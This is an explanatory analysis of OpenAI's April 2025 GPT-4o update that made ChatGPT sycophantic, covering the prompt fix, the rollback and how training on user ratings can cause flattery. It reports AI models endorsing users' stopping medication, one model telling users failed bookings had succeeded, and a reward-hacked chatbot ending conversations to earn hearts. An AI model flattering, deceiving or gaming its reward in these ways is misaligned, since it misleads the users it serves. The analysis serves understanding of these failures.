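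The instruction to avoid "ungrounded" praise also relies on the model to recognise when praise is unearned, which is the judgement the instruction is meant to correct. If training has led the model to rate a poor business plan as brilliant, it can follow the instruction and still call the plan brilliant.

The new prompt mentions flattery but not validation or encouragement, which were behind the more dangerous replies. Its instructions to be honest ought to cover both, but the model would have to infer that being honest with someone who has stopped their medication means expressing concern. It could drop words like "genius" and still tell the user, in sober and professional language, that stopping was a sound decision.

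Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised a related objection. He told Goldman that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Taken literally, his warning is about training, but a prompt carries a similar risk, because obvious praise is the easiest part of sycophancy for an instruction to remove.

If that happened, users' screenshots, the usual evidence, would make the fix look better than it was. Users post flattery they find ridiculous, but they are much less likely to post a calm endorsement of something they already wanted to do. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar point about HH. In a post that VentureBeat quotes, he wrote that people were talking about sycophancy that week because GPT-4o was "really,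 really bad at being a sycophant", and he expected later models to be harder to catch.

Adler raised this as a possibility and offered no evidence that HH behaved this way after the edit. To find out, a tester would have to score open praise and unjustified endorsement separately. If praise fell sharply and endorsement hardly changed, Adler's worry would be justified. If both fell together, the instruction would have had a broader effect than its wording specified.

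Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that targeted interventions might bring small improvements. But he said research suggested that fully solving the problem would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when a user told ChatGPT it had become too sycophantic, it agreed and, in the same sentence, flattered the user by saying that noticing this meant "operating at a higher level of self-awareness than most". This is a small example of the difficulty, but it doesn't show that the Sunday edit would fail, because a system prompt has more authority than a user's remark.

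### No published measurement of the edit

Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives a figure for how sycophantic HH was before or after the prompt change. In the longer one, OpenAI wrote that it made the edit "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", which describes the intended effect. McLaughlin, who was there at the time, made the more modest claim that the model was "slightly better".

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is an informal test by an Inc. reporter, whose article The Star reprinted. An X user had asked ChatGPT whether they were among the smartest, most interesting and most impressive people alive, and it had answered that they were "absolutely among" the most impressive people it had ever interacted with. When the reporter asked the same question, ChatGPT said only "one of the most interesting people I know". The reporter suggested that OpenAI's first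 fix might explain the difference.

The change to the system prompt might explain the difference between the two answers, but so might other things. The X user's answer drew on past conversations about economic history, classical music and Japanese kitchen knives, while the reporter presumably had a different history with ChatGPT. A model can also answer the same question differently each time. The measured answer the Verge editor got to the medication message is also weak evidence because it was a single reply.

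A reliable comparison would need many more replies. If the edit had cut the rate of fawning answers from 50 to 40 per cent, a tester would need about 385 replies under each prompt to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The tester would also have to use the same requests and users' saved memories under both prompts.

OpenAI removed the old lines and added the new ones at the same time, so even a clear improvement would not show which change had worked. It could have separated the effects by testing HH with the old text, with no personality instructions, and with the new text. Running the same tests on GG would have shown how much of the difference between GG and HH a prompt could remove.

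Outsiders had little time to try any of this on the live service, because the new prompt ran on HH for at most about a day before the older model began to replace HH.

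## The full rollback and the reasons for it

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, HH, and return to GG, the version from late March. The new system prompt went out late that night. If their dating is right, OpenAI did not wait to see how well the prompt worked before deciding on the rollback.

### From Sunday night to Wednesday

On Monday 28 April, the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to find out what had gone wrong. Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told the Times he remembered thinking they had to solve it "frickin' quickly". OpenAI began replacing HH the same day.

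Altman announced the rollback on X on Tuesday. In the post, reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), he wrote that the rollback had started "last night", probably Monday evening. He said all free users were already back on the older version and he hoped paying users would follow later that day. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that, according to OpenAI, every user had the older version by late Tuesday. These times are consistent with OpenAI's later statement that the rollback took around 24 hours. By Wednesday the press was reporting that the rollback was complete.

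Altman complained about the "annoying" personality on Sunday, about two days before the rollback finished. Fortune placed the complaint only hours before his Tuesday post, which made the sequence look faster than it was.

OpenAI said the rollback took 24 hours because it needed to keep the service stable, and gave no technical detail. A service of this size runs many copies of a model on many machines. Operators usually load the replacement onto some of them, send those machines a share of the traffic, and watch for errors before moving on to the rest. Switching all the machines at once would be quicker, but any mistake would then affect every user. OpenAI had also released HH gradually.

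The company didn't explain why it rolled back free users first. It had released the March version of GPT-4o in the opposite order. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI enhances GPT-4o with improved instruction following and more*, subscribers and developers got that version at once, and free users were to wait some weeks. Starting the rollback with free users may have been the quickest way to reduce the number of people talking to the version being withdrawn, since they presumably outnumbered subscribers. The order may also just reflect how OpenAI divides its machines. Because of the staggered rollback, a screenshot from Monday night or Tuesday could show either version, and a reader would need to know at least whether the user was paying to tell which.

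### Did the prompt change fail?

OpenAI made an edit on Sunday and followed it with a rollback on Monday. This sequence suggests that the company tried the easier fix first and found it too weak, but OpenAI has not said so in any published statement.

The timing doesn't rule it out. The new prompt ran on HH for less than a day before the rollback began, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Even if each person wrote only once a week, ChatGPT would receive about 50,000 messages a minute, so OpenAI could have collected a few hundred replies under the new prompt almost immediately.

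Scoring them would have been harder because OpenAI had no working release test for sycophancy, and the measures it could read quickly, ratings and usage, had already favoured HH. Staff could have concluded on Monday that the edit had failed only by reading replies themselves or relying on continuing complaints. They may have done so, but neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions such a check, and the Times report doesn't mention the prompt change.

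System prompts can reduce sycophancy, so we can't assume that the edit must have failed because prompts are weak. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a baseline system prompt and with one that told the model to put accuracy first. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in every model by more than the measurement uncertainty, but it also made every model more likely to withhold validation that the user deserved. On a smaller set of 200 scenarios, even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth had this side effect in two of four models.

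OpenAI's Sunday edit also asked for both warmth and honesty, so it may have had a similar side effect. The models in *FIGS* are much newer than GPT-4o and were not built with HH's fault, so the study can't show how well the edit worked in April 2025. But it does make the rollback poor evidence that the edit achieved little.

OpenAI's remarks about the limits of prompts, from Jang on Reddit and in the GPT-5 system card, all came after the rollback. Staff may well have held the same view on Sunday and decided for that reason that a prompt would not be enough. If so, they would have been predicting the edit's effect before seeing any results.

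### A stopgap, or a mistaken diagnosis?

In its 2 May account, OpenAI described the edit and the rollback in the same sentence and presented the edit as a way to limit the damage. Willison went slightly further by calling the edit a temporary fix, since OpenAI did not call it that or say when it had decided on the rollback.

Altman's Sunday post supports the idea that OpenAI planned its fixes in stages. He promised fixes "some today and some this week" before the edit went live, so OpenAI already expected to do more, whatever the edit achieved. He didn't say what the later fixes would be, and they could have been further prompt edits or a newly trained model.

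The best evidence for a stopgap is therefore the Times's dating of the decision to "by Sunday", which could be off by a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries were reconstructing the weekend seven months later, and their chronology is imprecise in at least one place. They put Altman's post about the "last couple of" updates after the HH debacle, although he wrote it on the Sunday, before the rollback had begun. If the company decided on Monday instead, people's first impressions of the edited model could have influenced the decision.

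McLaughlin's post on Monday makes it hard to believe that the new prompt was planned as a stopgap. He blamed the old prompt, didn't mention a rollback and called the new prompt an "antidote", which is an odd word for a measure meant to last a day. By Tuesday night, little more than a day later, OpenAI was publicly blaming the way it had trained the update instead.

That change suggests another account, in which staff blamed the prompt on Sunday, learned on Monday that it wasn't the cause, and then started the rollback. The timing allows for this, since the war room met on Monday and the rollback seems to have begun that evening. But according to the Times, the decision to revert came before the war room. A company convinced that the prompt was the cause would also have had little reason to give up the whole model.

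McLaughlin was one employee, and he may not have known about the rollback or may not have been free to announce it. His phrase "first fix" implies that more were coming.

The most likely account is that OpenAI decided on Sunday to withdraw HH and edited the prompt to reduce the harm in the meantime, and that at least one person involved thought the prompt was a real cause of the problem. The claim that OpenAI tested the edit and found it inadequate has the least support. An internal message from Monday describing how HH behaved under the new prompt could change that assessment, but none has become public.

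### Which version OpenAI restored

Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the restored version as GG. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from the previous November, but gives no source. OpenAI's two accounts mention only an "earlier" or "previous" version.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its running log of changes to its models, can help to settle the matter. It lists these updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT from November onwards:

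| Date | Improvements OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | More natural writing; better work with uploaded files |
| 29 January 2025 | Training data up to June 2024 instead of November 2023; better image analysis, maths, science and coding; more emojis |
| 27 March 2025 (GG) | Cleaner code that runs more reliably; better handling of complex instructions; fewer emojis |
| 25 April 2025 (HH) | Better timing in saving memories; better problem-solving in science and maths; more proactive conversation |

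On 29 April, OpenAI recorded that it had reverted "the most recent update". Undoing one update restores the March version. Returning to the November version would have meant undoing three updates and losing seven months of training data, and OpenAI would have had good reason to mention that.

The newsletter's error, if it is one, may come from how OpenAI names its models. When GG came out, developers could use it only under the label "chatgpt-4o-latest", which moves to a new version with each update. OpenAI said it would later bring the improvements to a model with a date in its name. Someone looking for the restored version's dated name might therefore have settled on an older one. The newsletter also gives HH a dated name in the same style, gpt-4o-2025-04-25, although Neowin reported at launch that developers could not yet use that version. This explanation is a guess, but the evidence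 for GG is strong without it.

Free users were still waiting for GG at the end of March, and HH arrived four weeks later. OpenAI's release notes don't list the date GG reached them. If some free users went straight from an older version to HH, the rollback gave them a model they had never used.

### Why OpenAI went no further back

Rolling back only as far as GG, the March update, was awkward because Altman's complaint about the "last couple of" updates covered it too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding.

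Without new training, OpenAI could not have kept those gains while restoring an older personality, because both depend on the same weights. It had to choose among complete versions of the model. Going back to January's version would have removed whatever flattery the March update had added, along with the update's improvements in coding and in handling detailed instructions.

Rolling back the March update would also have weakened OpenAI's position against its competitors. When that update came out, The Decoder reported that results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, suggested it put GPT-4o ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI had many programmers among its customers, so this was a lot to give up over a fault that had caused far less public complaint in March than the next update caused in April.

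OpenAI was therefore willing to lose a month of improvements to get rid of HH's behaviour, but not three months to get rid of GG's. In its first account, the company called GG, the restored version, "more balanced" in comparison with HH, but did not mention that Altman had criticised GG as well.

### The revised prompt stayed

The prompt that a user extracted from ChatGPT on 6 May suggests that the new instructions stayed in use after OpenAI withdrew HH. OpenAI has since confirmed that GG ran with a revised prompt. The GPT-5 system card says that OpenAI rolled back the new version and "also adjusted the system prompt for the model that remained in production", which was GG after the rollback.

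The card doesn't give the wording, so it could refer to a further edit as well as Sunday's. On 29 April, OpenAI had listed work on system prompts among the steps it was taking beyond the rollback. Its release notes don't settle this, because they have no entry for the Sunday edit. The entry for 12 May records a change to GPT-4o's instructions to make it call the image generator more reliably.

Whatever OpenAI intended on Sunday night, then, the edit became more than a stopgap. One plausible reason is that GG needed it too.

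Keeping the new prompt also makes the effect of the rollback harder to judge. If the old prompt stayed the same from March to April, which OpenAI has not confirmed, ChatGPT ran in four configurations that spring:

| Model | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GG | Late March to 24–25 April | From 28–29 April |
| HH | 24–25 April to 27 April | 27 April to 28–29 April |

Someone who found ChatGPT less flattering on Wednesday than on the previous Saturday was comparing the updated model, HH, under the old prompt with the restored model, GG, under the new one. Because both the model and the prompt had changed, the improvement can't be attributed to the rollback alone.

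### What made the rollback possible

OpenAI could restore GG without training or approving a new model, because GG had passed the company's review in March and had been answering users until the previous week. The alternative, retraining HH with different reward signals, would have left users with the faulty version, with or without a prompt patch, until the repaired one was ready.

OpenAI also controlled every copy of the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user asked for the option to review an update and then defer or decline it, as with Windows. Another replied that the ChatGPT app is only a portal to a model on OpenAI's servers, so users have nothing to download or postpone. This arrangement let OpenAI deliver HH to everyone within two days and remove it about as quickly.

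VentureBeat suggested that businesses worried about unwanted updates might prefer models they can host themselves. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. A developer can't push a bad update to a company that runs its own copy, but it also can't withdraw a faulty version. If HH had been self-hosted, OpenAI could have published a warning and a replacement, but each company would have decided whether to switch.

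OpenAI also did not need to know exactly what had gone wrong to roll back the update. Restoring the old weights removes any fault that training put into the new ones, whichever training change caused it. Four days after the rollback began, OpenAI still called its explanation an "early assessment" and said it was working to understand the failure fully.

A rollback works only if the fault lies in the part it replaces. If the old prompt had been the main cause, GG would have flattered users just as much under the same instructions. The same would be true if the fault had been in the memories that ChatGPT had saved about its users, which are stored outside the weights. By changing both the prompt and the model, OpenAI addressed the two main causes it suspected without having to choose between them, but it learned less about which one mattered.

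In June 2025, OpenAI similarly withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's replies, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. In its log, OpenAI gave that increase as the reason for the rollback but did not explain what caused it.

### What the rollback cost

Users lost the improvements that OpenAI had announced on 25 April, along with the update's fresher data.

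In the Reddit session that VentureBeat summarised, Jang acknowledged that some users enjoyed HH's outgoing, emoji-rich style and found it useful for brainstorming and design, while others found it off-putting. Jang said OpenAI would probably offer a choice of preset personalities later, but on 29 April nobody could choose to keep HH.

The rollback wasted a good deal of OpenAI's work. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that updates took tremendous effort. McLaughlin said at the launch that the withdrawn update was the quickest OpenAI had ever shipped for the main GPT-4o line. It came 29 days after GG, which had come 57 days after the January version.

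Altman promised on Tuesday that more fixes to the model's personality were coming, and OpenAI wrote that it was testing them. But apart from the May change to the image instructions, the company's release notes list no further update to GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it as ChatGPT's default model in August.

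## Why the update flattered users

OpenAI gave two explanations for the update's flattery. In the first, on 29 April, it wrote that it had been trying to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive and effective, and had focused too much on short-term feedback. As a result, the model tended to give replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

On 2 May, OpenAI blamed the combined effect of changes to user feedback, memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial but might also have moved the model towards sycophancy. The company believed that together they had weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so it had probably made the shift larger.

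Both explanations can be true, since giving more weight to user feedback leaves less for the other signals. But they suggest different mistakes. If OpenAI relied too heavily on quick ratings, the ratings were the problem. If several changes were harmless alone but harmful together, OpenAI might have been able to keep most of them, and its mistake was to combine them without checking their total effect on sycophancy.

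The two accounts also differ on how new the use of ratings was. In the first, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. In the second, it wrote that the update had introduced "an additional reward signal" built from them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, took this to mean that the company was using the clicks as a reward for the first time. Earlier models may have learned from the clicks less directly, for example through OpenAI's choice of training examples, but OpenAI hasn't said whether they did.

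### How small changes can add up

An invented example shows how the second explanation could work. Suppose training compares two replies to a user's business plan. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, and the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

- candid = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
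- flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering reply wins once 0.6w exceeds 0.2, or when w is greater than one third. Suppose approval starts with no weight and three separate training changes each add 0.12 to w.

| Changes made | w | Candid | Flattering | Candid reply's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Any one | 0.12 | 0.764 | 0.636 | 0.128 |
| Any two | 0.24 | 0.728 | 0.672 | 0.056 |
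| All three | 0.36 | 0.692 | 0.708 | −0.016 |

Each change passes if tested alone, and so does each pair, but all three together make flattery the better-paid reply.

A lead of 0.016 looks too small to matter, but training can turn it into a large difference in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about idealised reinforcement learning that rewards high scores while penalising departures from the original model. In the two-reply case, it gives:

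odds of flattery after training = odds before × e^(β × flattery's lead in reward)

β stands for how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the model initially flatters in half its replies and β is 50, another invented figure. It flatters in about 0.2 per cent of replies after one change, about 6 per cent after two, and 69 per cent after all three. A developer who had seen only the first two results would have had little reason to expect the third.

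The example is simpler than what OpenAI did. Newer training data and better use of memory don't change the weight on a reward signal, but they could help flattery win. For instance, if the model could use memory to learn what a particular user liked to hear, the flattering reply's approval score might rise from 0.9 to 1.0, which would lower the weight at which flattery wins from 0.33 to 0.29.

It also matters whether OpenAI was using the clicks for the first time. If approval already counted for 10 per cent of the score before April, any two of the three changes would have been enough.

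OpenAI's account has a gap because, without a release test for sycophancy, each change can only have looked beneficial on other measures. One change, most obviously the new reward signal, may have made the model sycophantic by itself without anyone noticing. A sycophancy test that recorded scores and not just passes would have helped even if no single change failed it. Scores can show a partial shift like the one in the example, where one change removes more than a third of the candid reply's lead.

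### Whether people reward flattery

OpenAI's explanation depends on users giving better ratings to agreeable replies. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) had found signs of this in 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset, where crowd workers had picked the more helpful reply in each pair. The researchers had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the workers' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The workers also favoured truthful replies.

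Sharma and colleagues then tested Claude 2's preference model, a program used in training that scores replies partly based on such human choices. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive reply that agreed with the user's mistake. The preference model scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher in 45 per cent of cases.

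Newer research makes the human preference look weaker and less uniform. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the replies were in three preference datasets. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the dataset that Anthropic's team had used, 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena (the leaderboard later called LM Arena) and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters in five countries. Much of this preference appeared in cases where agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

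The datasets differed most on mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, which are close to the personal advice that went wrong in April. The preference for agreement on such claims was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. One likely reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

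Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, making the same point. Schulman thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply, especially if that person is the user. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture this. A rater who shares the mistake in a prompt will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it, whereas an independent rater may not share it. Nobody has tested this on ChatGPT's ratings, but it is a reason to expect more bias in users' clicks than in paid raters' judgements. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues fit this expectation, as participants clearly preferred AI that validated them unconditionally, although its replies could make their judgement worse.

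Reward models can pick up the bias even when most raters prefer the truth. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. When they scored the replies with publicly available reward models, the agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

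The second half of that result supports OpenAI's claim that its primary reward signal had been limiting sycophancy. A reward that usually prefers corrections will train some sycophancy out of a model, and diluting that reward would let it return. Using the reward for Claude 2, Sharma and colleagues found that picking the best of several replies reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, but full reinforcement learning increased two of the three.

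### Training a model on approval

In November 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which tested what happens when a model is trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and trained it over several rounds. In each round, other language models simulated the users and rated each reply positive or negative, and the researchers trained the model on the results.

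In one setting, users talked about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave good ratings to replies that supported it. The model gave sensible answers at first, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage the urge. In another setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

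The researchers then changed the first setting so that most of the simulated users were sensible. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave them that encouragement. It continued to give everyone else good advice.

Williams and colleagues had trouble preventing this. Adding conventional safety training data, up to 75 per cent of the total, had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Using a second model to remove bad conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead started talking users out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather. Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected little of the change.

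The researchers simulated these users and designed their ratings to be exploitable. The experiment shows what training on bad feedback can do, but it doesn't measure how much bad feedback ChatGPT receives.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a Meta test with real users of the Meta AI chatbot, who can react to a reply with a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with different weights on that prediction. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

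| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The version with the highest weight also began ending conversations for no reason. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the model had learned that goodbyes get hearts. This is reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

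Han and colleagues ran the closest public experiment to what OpenAI describes. They added a signal based on user approval to an existing set of rewards. Users liked the resulting model better, but it became gushing and less helpful. The experiment didn't measure sycophancy, and a cheerful model doesn't necessarily agree with bad ideas, so the results better support OpenAI's account of HH's tone than of its advice.

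Such a signal can also come from a narrow set of replies. In their data, only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The reward model generalised from those replies, and training then changed the chatbot's personality for everyone. OpenAI hasn't published how often ChatGPT users rate replies thumbs up or thumbs down, or in which conversations.

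A more recent experiment best isolates advice. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on conversations with simulated users whose emotional reactions supplied the reward. They varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from zero to 50 per cent. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes, half of them written by people the forum had judged to be at fault.

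The original model told 34 per cent of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left that rate almost unchanged. The rate rose by three to four percentage points for every ten points of validation-seekers among the training users. The model could still tell guilty posters from innocent ones about as well as before, but it was more likely to side with both.

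Asking for honesty did not help much. When at-fault posters asked to be told if they were wrong, the model's endorsement of them still rose by 11 points on average, compared with 13 points without the request. This is another reason to doubt that the Sunday prompt edit could do much, although a user's request to a small model is weaker than an instruction in ChatGPT's system prompt.

Zhang et al. and Williams et al. found different patterns because their models had different information. The model targeted users who would reward bad advice when it could identify them, and otherwise lowered its standards for everyone. Zhang's team produced both results in the same system. Once they stated each user's goal during training, the model sided with nearly all the users seeking validation, whether or not they were in the wrong, and became stricter with most others.

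HH probably flattered users in general more than it singled out susceptible ones. For example, it flattered a journalist who had asked only for feedback on an outline. But ChatGPT also had information about its users, and a model that gave its worst advice to a few susceptible people would be hard to detect from a sample of ordinary conversations.

### Sycophancy from earlier in training

User approval can't be the only source of sycophancy, since even base models show some. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for other causes. The study ran three sycophancy tests on each of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, for nine comparisons in total. The models' developers had released versions from each stage of training.

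After supervised fine-tuning on example replies, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They recorded a model's internal activity on pairs of answers that differed only in whether they agreed with the user, then averaged the differences in activity to get a "direction" associated with agreement. To check it, they added that direction to the models' activity as they wrote. On a scale of 0 to 100, SmolLM3's sycophancy rose from 23 to 49.5 and Tülu 3's from 21.5 to 41.8, but OLMo 3's hardly changed.

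They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated the direction. In all three models, the top four datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, which also supplied between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. The highest-scoring data tended to be subjective and full of words such as "glad" and "fun". A developer could use this score to screen new data for sycophancy before training, although the researchers treat a high score as a hint, not proof, that a dataset causes the behaviour.

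Besides using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, the April update involved new post-training and fresher data. The new examples may have been more flattering than the old ones, in which case the ratings would explain less of the sycophancy.

But the study doesn't refute OpenAI's explanation, because a model can get most of its sycophancy early in training and still become noticeably worse when a developer adds a reward for approval. The study is about where sycophancy comes from in general, whereas the question about HH is why it was more sycophantic than GG, which had also been through supervised fine-tuning. The preference data for the open models also didn't come from millions of users rating replies to their own messages.

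Users were already complaining about flattery from the March version of GPT-4o before the April update came out. The reward signal that OpenAI added in April can't explain that earlier flattery. Either something else had already increased it, or OpenAI had been using ratings in a way that its second account doesn't describe.

### The uncertain role of memory

OpenAI was more cautious about memory than about user feedback, and blamed it only for some cases.

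Memory could matter in two ways. During training, a model given saved facts about a user can learn to adjust its replies to that person, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. In use, saved facts can affect an answer even if training hasn't changed. Lambert suggests that ChatGPT's memory may draw on key facts about the user, the user's standing instructions, a search of old conversations and perhaps recent ratings. Any of these could reveal what the user would like to hear.

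Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite sycophantic agreement, with and without a matching profile of the user placed just before the message. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Including earlier conversation also raised the rate, even when it came from a different person, but a long analytical text slightly lowered it. Prompt length alone therefore doesn't explain the increase.

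The study is evidence of the kind of broad effect OpenAI said it had not seen, at least on messages that invite agreement. But its profiles were synthetic, and it did not test ChatGPT's memory system. Memory can also explain the difference between HH and GG only if HH used it more or differently. The only memory change the release note mentioned was better timing in saving memories.

### Whether ratings should be a reward

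Lowe thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, called the company's use of feedback misguided and predicted that it would inevitably cause more failures like this one.

Shear thinks it is tolerable that a model rewarded for solving maths problems may find a shortcut, producing answers that technically pass but don't hold up. But if the reward comes from users, he argues, the easiest shortcut may be to influence them, or in his words to "hack our minds". The booking experiment is a small example, since the model earned good ratings by giving users a false belief.

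The difference between safe and unsafe rewards is less clear-cut than Shear suggests. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most during a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check. This result comes from one of the models they tested, on one test, but it means removing user ratings would not guarantee a model free of sycophancy.

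Companies have good reasons to keep using ratings in some form. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues argue that paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers and may not want what ordinary users want. Their reward model also predicted users' reactions well. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. A company that ignored ratings would be slower to notice when a new model had become unhelpful or irritating.

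These arguments support collecting ratings more strongly than training on them. A company can use thumbs-down clicks to find failures and then have someone decide what the reply should have been. The thumbs-up is harder to interpret. Lambert has long wondered who regularly clicks it, and suspects that it rewards replies that bait people into engaging. But OpenAI picked HH, a flattering model, because of user ratings, and a company could do the same without training on them.

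A developer that does train on approval can limit its influence. Han and colleagues suggest counting the user signal only when a reply scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. In the invented example, requiring a score of at least 0.7 on the primary signal would exclude the flattering reply, which scores 0.6, however much weight approval had. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from replies that agree with a false claim. With all three changes, a penalty of 0.016 would cancel the flattering reply's advantage and return the model to its original rate of flattery.

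Both methods need a way to recognise unwarranted agreement. If the primary signal gave the flattering reply 0.75, the reply would pass the 0.7 rule. A penalty has the same weakness, and Shapira's team warn that a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. But either method seems safer than a plain weighted sum, in which enough approval can make up for any fault.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

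Lambert says some well-respected people in AI believed that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction. He thinks it was a training and evaluation error. He says that people who train model behaviour at several companies told him they weren't thinking about user retention at all. This is hard to reconcile with the New York Times report that return rates were an important measure at OpenAI and helped HH win its A/B test. Both could be right if the people designing the training weren't thinking about retention but the people choosing the final version were, in which case the process could have favoured flattery without anyone intending it.

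OpenAI's two accounts contain too little detail to settle how the training went wrong. The company did not publish:

- what the primary reward signal measured
- the weight of each signal before and after the update
- how many ratings it used, or how it turned them into a score
- the full list of changes, which it ended with "among others"
- any figures for how sycophantic the model was at different stages.

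OpenAI also reported no ablations, in which a developer retrains a model without one of the changes to see what difference that change made. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately, so it may already have had the old model, three versions with one change each, and HH, which had all three. Scoring these five models for sycophancy would have shown whether one change was enough to cause the problem. If none was, training and scoring the three versions with two changes each would have shown how the changes combined.

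OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. The research makes this explanation plausible. Users' ratings can favour agreement, training can amplify a small bias, and a stronger reward can restrain it. But those experiments used other models and data, and often simulated users, so they can't establish which of OpenAI's changes mattered or whether the thumbs signal alone would have caused the problem.

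Outsiders can't run the missing tests without OpenAI's training data and reward models. They also can no longer measure how HH behaves, because OpenAI withdrew it before developers could use it through the API.

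## Whether the restored model was less sycophantic

GG, the version OpenAI restored, was one of the versions Altman had called "too sycophant-y". Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the rollback made it the default again for hundreds of millions of daily users. GG could be less sycophantic than HH and still flatter people a good deal.

Putting the same questions to both versions would help measure any improvement, but there seems to be no published test that scored both. While HH was live, a user jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". There seems to be no published record of GG's answer to that question.

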